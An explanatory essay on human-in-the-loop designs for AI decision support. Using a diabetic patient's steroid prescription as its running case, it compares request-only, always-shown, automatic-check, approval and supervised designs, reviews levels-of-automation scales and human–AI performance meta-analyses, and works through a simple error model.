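# Human-in-the-loop control and the safety of AI decision support

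## What does it mean for an AI to act only when a person asks?

Decision support software informs or advises a person who makes the decision. Doctors use it to check prescriptions, officials to assess claims, and air traffic controllers to spot aircraft on converging paths. Some of these tools are request-only, meaning that the AI gives output only when the decision-maker asks for it, and she can then use it however she likes. Other tools show their output without being asked. Request-only tools are clearly related to an older aim in computing, which is to augment people instead of replacing them.

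People attach the phrase "human in the loop" to nearly all of these tools, often to suggest that they are safe. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) quote a typical definition, which requires only that human input stay in the process "at some level", and call it so vague as to be practically meaningless. The phrase is unclear partly because it covers both a person's power to start the AI and their power to accept, change or reject what it proposes.

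### One prescription, five designs

A doctor treating a diabetic patient for a painful knee injury is about to prescribe oral steroids, which will help the pain but tend to raise blood sugar. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to describe one kind of AI assistance, but the doctor could encounter at least five kinds.

In a request-only design, the assistant in the clinic's software stays blank until the clinician types something. If she asks whether steroids are safe for this patient, she gets an answer, though the answer may be wrong. If she doesn't ask, she writes the prescription just as she would have without the assistant.

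With always-shown advice, the AI's recommendation appears on every case without a request. When a clinician opens the record of a patient with diabetes and a knee problem, a panel already shows a suggested treatment for the knee. The panel also appears for the next patient, who has a mild sprain and no diabetes.

An automatic check reviews every case in the background and produces a message only when it detects a problem. Most of a doctor's prescriptions go through without one, but if she prescribes steroids for a patient with diabetes, she sees a warning that the patient has diabetes and that she should reconsider. She can still prescribe the steroids.

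In an approval design, the AI proposes an action and carries it out only if a person agrees. For example, the software drafts an order for a painkiller, with a dose, and sends it to the pharmacy once a clinician clicks to approve it.

The remaining possibility is an AI that acts while a person watches, which is called supervised automation. The software sends the order itself, and the doctor sees it in a list and can cancel it. Writers on military and aviation systems often call this "human on the loop". Wilson and colleagues explain that the term usually means a person could intervene but does not have to.

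Under always-shown advice and under the automatic check, the doctor has the final say but no part in starting the AI. The reverse happens if she tells the software to sort out a patient's pain relief and it picks a drug and sends the order. She started the AI but had no say over the drug. Agents that take many steps after a single instruction make this arrangement more common. Requiring her approval gives her the final say but doesn't determine what starts the AI. The software might draft the order when she presses a button or when she closes her notes.

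An AI that has to wait for a request can still be highly capable. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) distinguish two senses of "autonomy" in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. Self-sufficiency is how far a machine can work without outside help, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. Self-directedness is how free it is from outside control, and NASA's engineers allowed the Mars rover very little of that. A request-only assistant might diagnose every case a doctor brings to it better than she does and still have almost no self-directedness. The design limits when the AI runs, but not how capable it is or how persuasive its answers are.

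A person can have more or less of the final say. Johnson and colleagues ask who really holds the power when a computer fetches the options, can filter them, and the person has no other way to learn what they are. A doctor who picks from a list of three drugs decides only among those three. The final say also depends on having time to use it. In *Automation as alien*, Sheridan (2014), one of the founders of this field, imagines software that spots a possible collision and alerts a controller who is busy with something else. The controller has the right to decide, but Sheridan asks whether there will be time to drop the other task, understand the situation, choose a response and radio the aircraft.

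### The levels of automation

The best-known scale for dividing decisions between people and computers comes from undersea robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people could control remote vehicles and their mechanical arms. They did not think fully autonomous machines were available for such work, and they set out ten levels ranging from full manual control to full computer control. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that they created the scale because the prevailing notion at the time was that a system was either automated or it wasn't. It also notes that they never meant the scale as guidance for designers.

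Most later work uses a condensed wording from 2000, which Johnson and colleagues reprint. At level 1 the computer "offers no assistance". At level 2 it offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it "narrows the selection down to a few", and at level 4 it "suggests one alternative". At level 5 it "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6 the person gets "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". From level 7 upwards the computer acts first. It always informs the person at level 7, "only if asked" at level 8, and "only if it, the computer, decides to" at level 9. Level 10 leaves the person out altogether.

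| Design | Who starts the AI | Who has the final say | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request-only | The doctor | The doctor | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Always-shown advice | The software, on every case | The doctor | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Automatic check | The software, when it detects a problem | The doctor | 4, loosely |
| Approval design | Either | The doctor | 5 |
| Supervised automation | The software | The doctor, if she steps in soon enough | 6 or 7 |

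The scale gives request-only assistance and always-shown advice the same grade because it measures how much of the decision the computer takes over, regardless of who started the computer. Cummings (2014) similarly observes in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* that the scale addresses who has the authority to make the final decision, and only to a much smaller degree how the person and the computer work together.

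Level 9 resembles an automatic check in that the computer determines whether the person hears anything, but at level 9 the computer has already acted. The scale therefore distinguishes who prompts the exchange of information only at levels where the person has lost the final say, and not for a doctor who still makes the decision.

The original 1978 table was more detailed than the condensed list. According to Johnson and colleagues, it ran to three pages, with separate columns for what the person and the computer do, and it broke each decision into functions: request options, get options, select action, approve action, start action, and tell. Only the person could request options, and only the computer could tell. Johnson and colleagues infer that the scale assumes a human supervisor who starts the activity and has an implied duty to monitor it. Sheridan and Verplank thus assumed that the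 person always starts the activity. That seems fair for an operator controlling an underwater arm, but it fails for software that reads every prescription in a clinic. The condensed list describes only the computer's part, so readers can't see this assumption in it. The 1978 title also confined the scale to "a single elemental decisive step", a limit that later users mostly forgot. Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously people took the levels.

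Revisions have only partly fixed this. Sheridan's own 2014 version has nine levels and still begins its advisory ones with the computer suggesting or recommending, without specifying whether anyone asked. PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, an engineers' wiki page, has a different revision that does separate the two cases, though it gives no source for the change. Its level 2 is "human asks computer to suggest options" and its level 3 is "computer suggests options to human". But this makes asking a low level on a single scale, as if a computer that waits for a request must leave the action to the person. The scale has no level for the doctor who told the software to sort out the pain relief, because she both made the request and left the action to the software.

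Wilson and colleagues read the older scales more generously. They write that "a combination of sequencing and initiative" usually separates the levels, meaning whether the machine's suggestion comes before or after the person's contribution, and whether the machine acts unless someone stops it or waits for an instruction. Levels 5 and 6 do differ in whether the machine waits for an instruction before acting, but this doesn't settle whether it offers advice without being asked.

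Another criticism is that the ten levels use a single dimension. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman objects that this makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He proposes two separate axes, with designers aiming for a high level of both. Many people would find this attractive for the clinic, since a very capable assistant could leave prescribing to the doctor. But Shneiderman still treats human control as one quantity, and a doctor can have a lot of control in one sense and none in the other.

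### Human-in-the-loop and AI-in-the-loop

Natarajan and colleagues make a distinction that sounds similar to the one between request-only tools and other systems. They use "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the AI is in charge and people give it corrections, labels or advice. For example, a person can flag an unsuitable video on a recommendation service, and the AI considers the feedback but still decides what to show. In an "AI-in-the-loop" system, the person is in charge and the AI supports her. The doctor's practice is an AI-in-the-loop system because it would exist without the software. They argue that many systems called human-in-the-loop are really AI-in-the-loop, and that the mislabelling does harm, mainly by leading to bad evaluation. Developers can reasonably judge a recommender by its accuracy, but to judge an assistant for doctors they need to know what happens to the patients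 and compare the work with and without the AI.

That advice about evaluation is sound, and the evidence from medicine depends on it. However, the line depends on who has the final say, not on who starts the AI. In their steroid case, the doctor does not ask the AI anything. The AI intervenes to point out that the patient has diabetes and that she should reconsider. She may reply that the pain is acute and relieving it comes first, or she may reply that the patient never told her about the diabetes and change the prescription. This automatic check is their model of a system in which the human is "fully in control".

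The doctor's second reply shows why it matters whether an assistant checks automatically or only when asked. She did not know about the diabetes, so she had no reason to ask about it. With a request-only assistant, she would have had the same authority over the prescription, but the patient would quite possibly have gone home with the steroids.

The boundary between human-in-the-loop and AI-in-the-loop systems is also less clear than the names suggest. Natarajan and colleagues class fraud detection, where the AI flags transactions and people confirm them, as automation with a human in the loop, even though people formally make the final decision. They also say that the two kinds of system are usually nested. Identifying drug interactions is a well-understood problem that suits automation, whereas general diagnosis does not. A warning about steroids in a diabetic patient addresses a similarly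 narrow, well-understood problem within a consultation that the doctor leads. Calling the whole consultation AI-in-the-loop is correct, but it leaves open how the warning should run.

### Safety properties and kinds of error

A safety property is a feature of the whole system, including its people, that affects how often the system causes harm, how severe the harm is, or how recoverable it is. The number of patients who leave the clinic with the wrong drug is a fact about the system, while the accuracy of the warning software is a fact about one component. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework by researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly measure the effectiveness of human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, a person's formal authority over the AI is not effective oversight unless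 it changes outcomes.

Five properties are useful for comparing the designs. The simplest is the error rate. The kind of error also matters, since two clinics with the same error rate may be harming different people. In Gaube and colleagues' example of software that looks for bleeding in head scans, the risks include missed findings, delayed diagnoses and unnecessary treatment.

Whether an AI acts only on request also affects what happens when it gets worse or stops working. Models can drift, meaning their performance degrades over time, and a power cut can make them unavailable. Either problem will affect a clinic whose doctors consult the assistant twice a day differently from one where every record shows a recommendation.

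A fourth property is whether anyone notices errors. A radiologist may catch a mistake in one patient's report, but drift may only be visible to someone who looks at results over many patients. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat checking individual reports and monitoring results over many patients as separate layers of oversight.

The last is who can take over, and a person can have the authority to do so without the ability. Sheridan recounts the 2013 crash of Asiana flight 214 at San Francisco. The pilot flying moved the thrust levers to idle, which switched the automatic throttle into a mode in which it no longer controlled airspeed. None of the three pilots watching the approach noticed. The aircraft slowed and struck the seawall after the crew tried to abort the landing at 100 feet. The crew had started the automation and had full authority to override it, but neither kind of control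 helped because they did not know the throttle had stopped controlling airspeed. A doctor supervising automatic orders faces a similar problem because the work is monotonous, and Cummings reports that people find it very hard to sustain focused attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes.

A problem missed because the AI did not point it out is called an omission error. For example, the doctor prescribes the steroids and gets no warning, either because a check failed to detect the diabetes or because nobody consulted the assistant. A commission error is a mistake made by following wrong AI advice, as when the software recommends steroids for this patient and the doctor agrees. Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, produces both kinds of error. A doctor with this bias may take a blank screen as proof that the prescription is fine, or trust a recommendation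 over the blood sugar reading in front of her.

Overreliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. Both terms describe how a person responded to a particular piece of advice, whereas automation bias is a general tendency to favor such advice. A design that reduces overreliance may increase underreliance, because whatever makes a doctor slower to accept bad advice may also make her slower to accept good advice. If she dismisses a correct warning about a patient's diabetes after ten pointless warnings, that is underreliance, even though she had the final say.

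## Is that the same as augmenting people instead of replacing them?

The people who developed the idea of augmentation in the 1950s and 1960s held quite different views about whether the machine should wait for instructions. Today it seems natural to say that an assistant that stays blank until a doctor types a question augments her instead of replacing her, because it leaves the work with her.

### Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart

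W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. His *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956) argues that solving a problem amounts to selecting the right answer from many possible ones. Producing candidates is easy, he argued, because even random noise contains every answer if it goes on long enough. Selecting is harder, but a person can amplify it by doing it in two stages. For example, a gardener chooses a sieve, which then separates the stones from the soil. Ashby measured the gain in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. If he decides which of two plumbers to ring, he makes a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits.

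Ashby wanted to build machines on the same principle. A person would specify an acceptable economy, for example one with fewer than 100,000 unemployed and fewer than ten violent crimes a week. A machine coupled to the economy would then reject one state after another until it reached one that met the conditions, "without further reference to the designer". His Homeostat, four linked boxes of components with a needle for each, was a small working example. If a bystander altered the connections at random, the machine tried new settings, from a stock of about 300,000, until all four needles came back to the centre, without anyone telling it to. The owner of an intelligence amplifier therefore chooses the goal, but after that she doesn't start the machine's steps or have the final say over them. She gets a better economy, but her own understanding of economics doesn't improve.

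J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, tracked his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours putting six sets of speech measurements into comparable form, and needed only a few seconds after that to see what he wanted to know. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed that computers take over this routine work. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and deal with the very unlikely situations that no program covered.

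Licklider wanted the computer to take some initiative, though. He distinguished symbiosis from older systems, in which the human operator supplied the initiative and direction and the machinery only extended his arm or his eye. He called this "mechanically extended man", a phrase he borrowed from the engineer J. D. North. He hoped that as a person worked by trial and error, the computer would cooperate by "turning up flaws in the reasoning". It might also suggest what to do, as the American air-defence system SAGE already did. He gave the computer a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and in recognising what was relevant, so people would still have the final say. In terms of initiative, an assistant that acts only on request looks more like mechanical extension than symbiosis.

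Licklider did not think replacing people was wrong in principle. He expected machines eventually to outdo the brain in most of its functions, and he proposed human-computer symbiosis for the interim. He guessed that people would have about 15 years to use it, but said it might be 10 or 500.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, came closest to the request-only design. His *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) defined augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for her needs, and solve it. His example was an imaginary architect working at a screen with a computer "clerk". The architect calls up a view of the hillside, asks for catalogue data and enters the thickness of the walls, and the clerk responds each time. When he checks whether glare from the windows could blind drivers on the road above, the clerk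 calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. An architect who never thought of glare would presumably get no such warning, just as the doctor who didn't know about her patient's diabetes got none from her request-only assistant.

Augmenting people depends on what Engelbart called "executive capability", the ability to call on the right process at the right time, which he thought came from habit, strategy and rules of thumb. He treated the computer as only one means of augmentation, alongside language, methods and training. To show how much a tool can matter, he and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and tried writing with it. They wrote more slowly and less precisely, and he wondered how civilisation would have turned out if people had never had anything better. But he thought the amplified intelligence belonged to the whole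 system of a trained person and their tools. On this view, installing an assistant in a hospital doesn't augment its doctors until they know when and how to use it.

### Fitts's list and the Greek Oracle

An older approach was to divide the work between people and machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, which included a list comparing people with the machines of the day. According to the list, people were better at perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago and exercising judgment, while machines were better at responding quickly, repeating routine tasks, calculating and doing many things at once. Designers could use the list to give each task to whichever did it better.

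Licklider drew up a similar comparison, but he expected human and machine contributions to blend so completely in many operations that they would be hard to separate. Dividing the work tends to lead to automatic checks, because once designers have given a task to a machine, they have no particular reason to make it wait for a request. If checking for drug interactions is the software's job, it might as well check every prescription. Engelbart's architect, by contrast, keeps the whole job and asks for help with parts of it. Fitts's comparisons also go out of date as machines improve. He judged people better at recognizing patterns, but hospitals now use software to spot growths in colonoscopy video.

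The early medical expert systems worked more like a visiting specialist than like an automatic check or Engelbart's clerk. They applied rules and facts collected from specialists. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, which advised on treating bacterial infections, and a group in Pittsburgh built INTERNIST-1, which tackled diagnosis across internal medicine. A doctor with a hard case would type in what she knew about the patient. The program prompted her for more information and then returned its conclusions.

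Randolph Miller helped develop INTERNIST-1, but he and Fred Masarie came to reject this way of working. They explained why in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990). In this model, the doctor is assumed to be unable to solve the problem herself, so she hands over all her findings and then passively answers the program's questions until it gives its answer. Miller and Masarie objected that the doctor knows the patient far better than the program does, and that she should steer the program and use whichever of its functions she finds helpful. Their later program, Quick Medical Reference, could still act as a consultant, but doctors could also use it like an electronic textbook, for example to look up which diseases might explain a particular finding.

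A doctor consulting the oracle had both kinds of control. She decided whether to start a consultation, and she could ignore the result. Miller and Masarie criticised how the work was shared during the consultation, when the program did the reasoning and the doctor supplied the data. They did not object to the doctor having to start the consultation, since their replacement also required that.

### Four combinations

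Augmentation is an aim, while request-only control is a rule about what triggers the AI's output. Designers can adopt either one without the other. They can aim to augment people and fail, so "augmentation" is also used for a measured result, meaning that people do better with the AI than they did alone.

Chatbots show that a tool used only on request may or may not augment people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases to diagnose. Half of them could use the language model GPT-4 as well as their normal reference sources. Those doctors had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, yet the doctors who could use it gained little or nothing.

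*GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), by members of the same research group, tested 92 doctors on deciding what to do next for a patient. Those with access to the model scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, so a tool that helps only on request did augment its users. The smaller diagnosis trial does not rule out a benefit of the same size, because its margin of error ran from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. But doctors had to ask for help in both trials, and that did not guarantee a measurable gain.

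Letting doctors choose when to consult the software doesn't prevent copying either. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors could consult a language model whenever they liked. For some of them, the researchers planted serious errors in its advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors reasoned less accurately than the ones who got sound advice. The trial had no group working without AI, so the researchers could not tell whether bad advice was worse than none. Still, a doctor who asks about every patient and copies the answers has let the software replace her judgment, even if it answers only when asked.

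Some tools that give unrequested alerts improve doctors' performance. During a colonoscopy, software can examine the video continuously and mark anything that looks like a polyp. When Repici and colleagues tested this in 685 patients, doctors using the software found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% for doctors without it. Most of the extra adenomas were small, and the researchers did not measure whether fewer patients went on to develop cancer. The doctor still decides what to remove but does not control when the software marks something.

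Augmentation and replacement can also happen together. In Sweden, the MASAI trial compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the standard practice of having two people read each one, in almost 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard practice, and their reading workload was 44% lower.

The fourth combination is a tool that acts without a request and isn't meant to improve anyone's judgment. Sánchez gives the example of a system that examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. In a trial of 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, and no specialist reviewed its results at the clinic. For the eye specialist, this is replacement. A general clinic without one might reasonably call it augmentation, since its staff can now offer the test.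 Engelbart's definition allows for this because he was interested in what the whole system could do, but any claim of augmentation then has to specify whose capability has grown.

Sánchez suggests that the pattern comes from how easily a doctor can check the AI's output and has little to do with who starts the AI. A doctor can check a mark on a colonoscopy video by looking at the marked spot. A chatbot gives its diagnosis as a finished conclusion in fluent prose, and checking it takes about as much reasoning as reaching a diagnosis independently. He offers this only as a hypothesis, since no trial has tested it directly. If he is right, a request-only tool that pointed to a relevant test result might help a doctor more than one that named the disease.

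The argument that request-only tools are the safest route to augmentation depends on how people use them. A doctor who consults an assistant twice a day plausibly keeps practising the work and avoids the loss of skill that Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). But the request-only rule doesn't limit how often she asks or make her think first.

### How people and AI perform together on average

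The best-known meta-analysis on this subject, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and each measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

They measured augmentation by comparing the combination with people alone. They also measured synergy, which requires the combination to beat both the people alone and the AI alone, so they compared it with whichever of those did better. To put accuracy scores, error rates and quality ratings on one scale, they used a statistic called Hedges' g:

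g = J × (mean of the combination − mean of the baseline) / s

Here s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. A g of 0 means the combination did exactly as well as the baseline.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people did better on average with AI than without it, an augmentation effect of g = 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, someone of average ability working with the AI would outscore about 74% of people working without it. For synergy, which compares the combination with whichever of the two was stronger alone, they found an average g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), meaning the combination did worse on average.

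One set of experiments in their data shows how both results can be true. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. The AI helped them a lot, but they would have done better to accept all its answers. When the same researchers switched the task to identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

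That contrast held across the whole collection. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (synergy g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the doctors who most need advice would be the worst at telling good advice from bad.

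Results also depended on the type of task. When people chose between fixed options, which accounted for about 85% of the results, g for synergy was −0.27. When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, it was 0.19. With only 34 results for creating, that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think that creating usually involves a lot of routine filling-in, which people can leave to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer and the person then picked one. A doctor does both types of task, for example deciding on a painkiller and then writing a referral letter.

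Results vary widely around these averages, and the average for augmentation may be somewhat too high. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people, though they found no such signs for synergy. Many of the experiments also used a single measure of overall accuracy. The researchers point out that in work like radiology, a combination with lower average accuracy, and so a lower g, could still be preferable if the people in it prevent rare but very serious mistakes.

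There was also some reason to think that the losses were fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people can supervise AI systems, notes that among the studies from 2022 and 2023 in the 2024 results, the combination was neither better nor worse overall than the stronger partner. This might have been because newer AI was easier to work with.

Later evidence doesn't support this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, using almost entirely different studies. They had AI agents find the papers and extract the numbers, and they plan to keep updating the results. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. The g was 0.53 for augmentation and −0.35 for synergy. When the researchers removed the experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank to −0.20 but remained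 statistically significant.

The newer figure for synergy is less certain than the one for augmentation, because only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The automated method could also introduce mistakes. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves. A second AI model from another developer also repeated samples of the work. It agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include and found no wrong numbers in the extracted data.

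The 2026 analysis changes some details. In 2024, explaining the AI's answer to people made no significant difference, but in the newer studies people gained more when the AI explained itself. Augmentation and synergy were also greater when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. This seems to support Fitts's way of dividing the work, a question the 2024 collection could not settle because only three of its experiments had tried it. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these comparisons are exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

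They also found that AI outperformed people mainly on decision tasks, while the two were about equally good at creating. If AI continues to improve, there will probably be more decisions that it makes better alone than with a person. Doctors would then gain more from using AI, and hospitals would have a stronger case for leaving doctors out.

Neither analysis can show whether it matters who starts the AI. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 collection, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the averages mostly describe that arrangement. Vaccaro and colleagues recorded the type of task, the type of AI, whether it gave explanations or confidence levels, and several other features of each experiment, but not whether people had to ask for the AI's advice. The 2026 results don't make that comparison either.

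## Which errors can a request-only design prevent, and which does it leave?

A request-only assistant can neither correct nor mislead a doctor who doesn't consult it. A small model helps to work out when the lost corrections outweigh the avoided mistakes.

### The model

Suppose a doctor makes many yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to give a patient steroids. Without AI, she gets a share h of them wrong.

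Now she gets a request-only assistant. She may sense when she is likely to be wrong, so she asks with probability q1 in the cases she would get wrong and q0 in the cases she would get right. Cases that are hard for a doctor may also be hard for the AI, so it is wrong at rate a1 in the first group and a0 in the second. When its advice differs from her own view, she adopts it with probability c if it is right and w if it is wrong. If she rejects it, she keeps her original decision.

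In the cases she would get wrong, the AI helps only if she asks, its advice is right and she adopts it. That happens in a share q1(1 − a1)c of those cases, and in the rest her mistake stands. In the cases she would get right, the AI does damage only if she asks, its advice is wrong and she follows it, which happens in a share q0·a0·w. Adding the two together gives

error rate = h[1 − q1(1 − a1)c] + (1 − h)q0·a0·w

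With always-shown advice, q1 and q0 both equal 1.

Here is an invented example, with numbers that come from no study. The doctor is wrong 10% of the time (h = 0.10). She asks in 40% of the cases she would get wrong and 20% of those she would get right (q1 = 0.4, q0 = 0.2). The AI is wrong in 30% of the first kind of case and 5% of the second (a1 = 0.3, a0 = 0.05). She adopts right advice 70% of the time and wrong advice 40% of the time (c = 0.7, w = 0.4). Over 1,000 cases, rounded to whole numbers, the errors look like this:

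| Source of error | No AI | Request-only | Always-shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own mistake, and no advice | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Her own mistake, and the AI was wrong too | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| Her own mistake, after she rejected right advice | 0 | 8 | 21 |
| A new mistake, from following wrong advice | 0 | 4 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 84 | 69 |

The request-only assistant corrects 20 of her 100 mistakes and causes about 4 new ones, leaving about 84. Always-shown advice corrects 49 and causes 18, leaving 69. Both designs achieve augmentation, since she makes fewer errors than she would alone, but only always-shown advice achieves synergy, since the AI alone would make 75 errors. Of the roughly 84 errors left under the request-only design, 60 are cases in which she was wrong and didn't ask.

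### When the AI gets worse

Suppose the software drifts, perhaps because the clinic starts seeing a different mix of patients. Its error rates rise to a1 = 0.6 and a0 = 0.3, but the doctor doesn't notice, so she asks for advice and follows it as before. Always-shown advice now leads to 180 errors per 1,000 cases, and the request-only assistant to about 110. Both are worse than using no AI, but the request-only assistant adds about 10 errors, compared with 80 for always-shown advice.

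The gap would be wider if people followed wrong advice more readily than in the invented example. Participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) adopted a model's suggestions at a rate of 0.77 when it was right and 0.61 when it was wrong. With those rates as c and w, there would be 234 errors after the drift with always-shown advice and 121 with request-only advice. Before the drift there would be 74 and 84, so always-shown advice would still have been the better choice while the software worked well.

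To find the point where the two designs are equal, it is enough to look at the cases in which the doctor would not have asked, because those are the only ones the designs treat differently. Showing her advice on all of them corrects some mistakes and causes others. The request-only design has the lower error rate when the mistakes caused outnumber the mistakes corrected:

(1 − h)(1 − q0)a0·w > h(1 − q1)(1 − a1)c

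Before the drift, the left side is 14 cases per 1,000 and the right side is 29, so always-shown advice does better by 15. After the drift, the left side is 86 and the right side is 17, so request-only advice does better by 69. Requiring people to ask prevents more harm when the AI is bad, but it also loses more of the AI's help when the AI is good.

If only a0 changes, the designs are equal when it reaches about 0.10, double its starting value. A small rise in a0 affects many patients because there are nine cases the doctor would get right for every one she would get wrong.

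For the same reason, one tool can help an average doctor and harm an expert. If an expert errs in only 2% of cases and the other starting numbers stay the same, always-shown advice raises her errors from 20 to about 30 per 1,000. The request-only assistant leaves them at 20 because it corrects as many mistakes as it causes. In practice, an expert may be better at spotting bad advice, which would lower w.

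Most of the value of asking comes from asking in the right cases. If the doctor asked at random, so that q1 and q0 were equal, her error rate would be an average of the rates with no AI and with always-shown advice, so it could not be lower than both. If she asked in every case she would otherwise get wrong and in no others, she would make only 51 errors, far fewer than with always-shown advice. With q0 at 0.2, she would have to ask in about 71% of the cases she would get wrong, instead of 40%, to match always-shown advice. That is hard when the case contains no sign that she should ask, as with the diabetic patient.

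### What the model takes for granted

The model uses the same c and w whether or not the doctor requested the advice, which is probably false. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people were more likely to ask for advice when they had little confidence in themselves or a lot in the AI. Such people may accept whatever advice they get. If c rises to 0.9 and w to 0.6 for requested advice, the request-only total falls from 84 to 80 while the AI works well, but rises from 110 to 118 after the drift, so the design then protects the doctor less.

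Always-shown advice might have the opposite problem, because a doctor who sees a panel on every record may stop reading it, which lowers both c and w. If c falls to 0.3 and w to 0.2, always-shown advice leads to 88 errors, more than the request-only assistant, even though the AI is as accurate as before.

This assumption also matters for automatic checks. Suppose a check shows a message only when the doctor's decision differs from the AI's answer. In the model, this check has the same error rate as always-shown advice, because advice that agrees with the doctor never changes her decision. But she would see 115 messages per 1,000 cases instead of 1,000 panels. Any difference in safety between the two designs must therefore come from how people respond, such as how soon they tire of the messages.

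The model also gives every error equal weight. If a mistake caused by the AI counted as slightly more than two of the doctor's own, the request-only design would do better even before the drift. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that overreliance on health advice does more damage than underreliance, because acting on a wrong answer may lead to a wrong dose, while being conservative is usually safe. That seems right where doing nothing is safe, but it is less convincing in the steroid case, where a doctor who gets no warning goes ahead with the prescription. The patient's blood sugar rises by the same amount whoever made the mistake, so the weights should depend on the injury. A hospital might have other reasons to count the AI's errors more heavily, such as public trust.

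Finally, the model covers one decision at a time and holds h fixed. It therefore understates the value of request-only designs if always seeing advice erodes doctors' skill and raises h over the years, and overstates it if asking for advice takes time away from other patients.

### Decision-theoretic accounts of reliance

Decision theory studies how to choose well given what one knows and what is at stake. The most careful attempt to apply it to AI advice is by Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is to accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, because nobody making a decision knows which it is. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she goes with the AI when its recommendation differs from her own:

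γ = Pr[final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ her own]

They then compare real people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and both recommendations, and picks whichever has the better expected result. They split the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

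In the invented example, with always-shown advice and the AI in its original state, the doctor and the AI disagree in 115 cases, and the AI is right in 70 of them. She follows it in 67, so her reliance level is 58%, close to the ideal 61%, but the AI is right in only 49 of those 67. If the records contained enough information to tell good advice from bad, an ideal decision-maker would make 30 errors, against 75 for someone who always followed the AI, so combining the doctor and the AI could prevent at most 45 errors. The doctor makes 69 errors, which is only 6 fewer than always following the AI. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI exactly as often as she does would make 33. Her reliance loss is therefore 3 cases and her discrimination loss is 36, so encouraging her to trust the AI slightly more would do almost nothing for her patients.

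Guo and colleagues found this pattern in data from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had caused overreliance, since people did better with them when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Their performance suffered far more because they chose the wrong questions on which to follow it.

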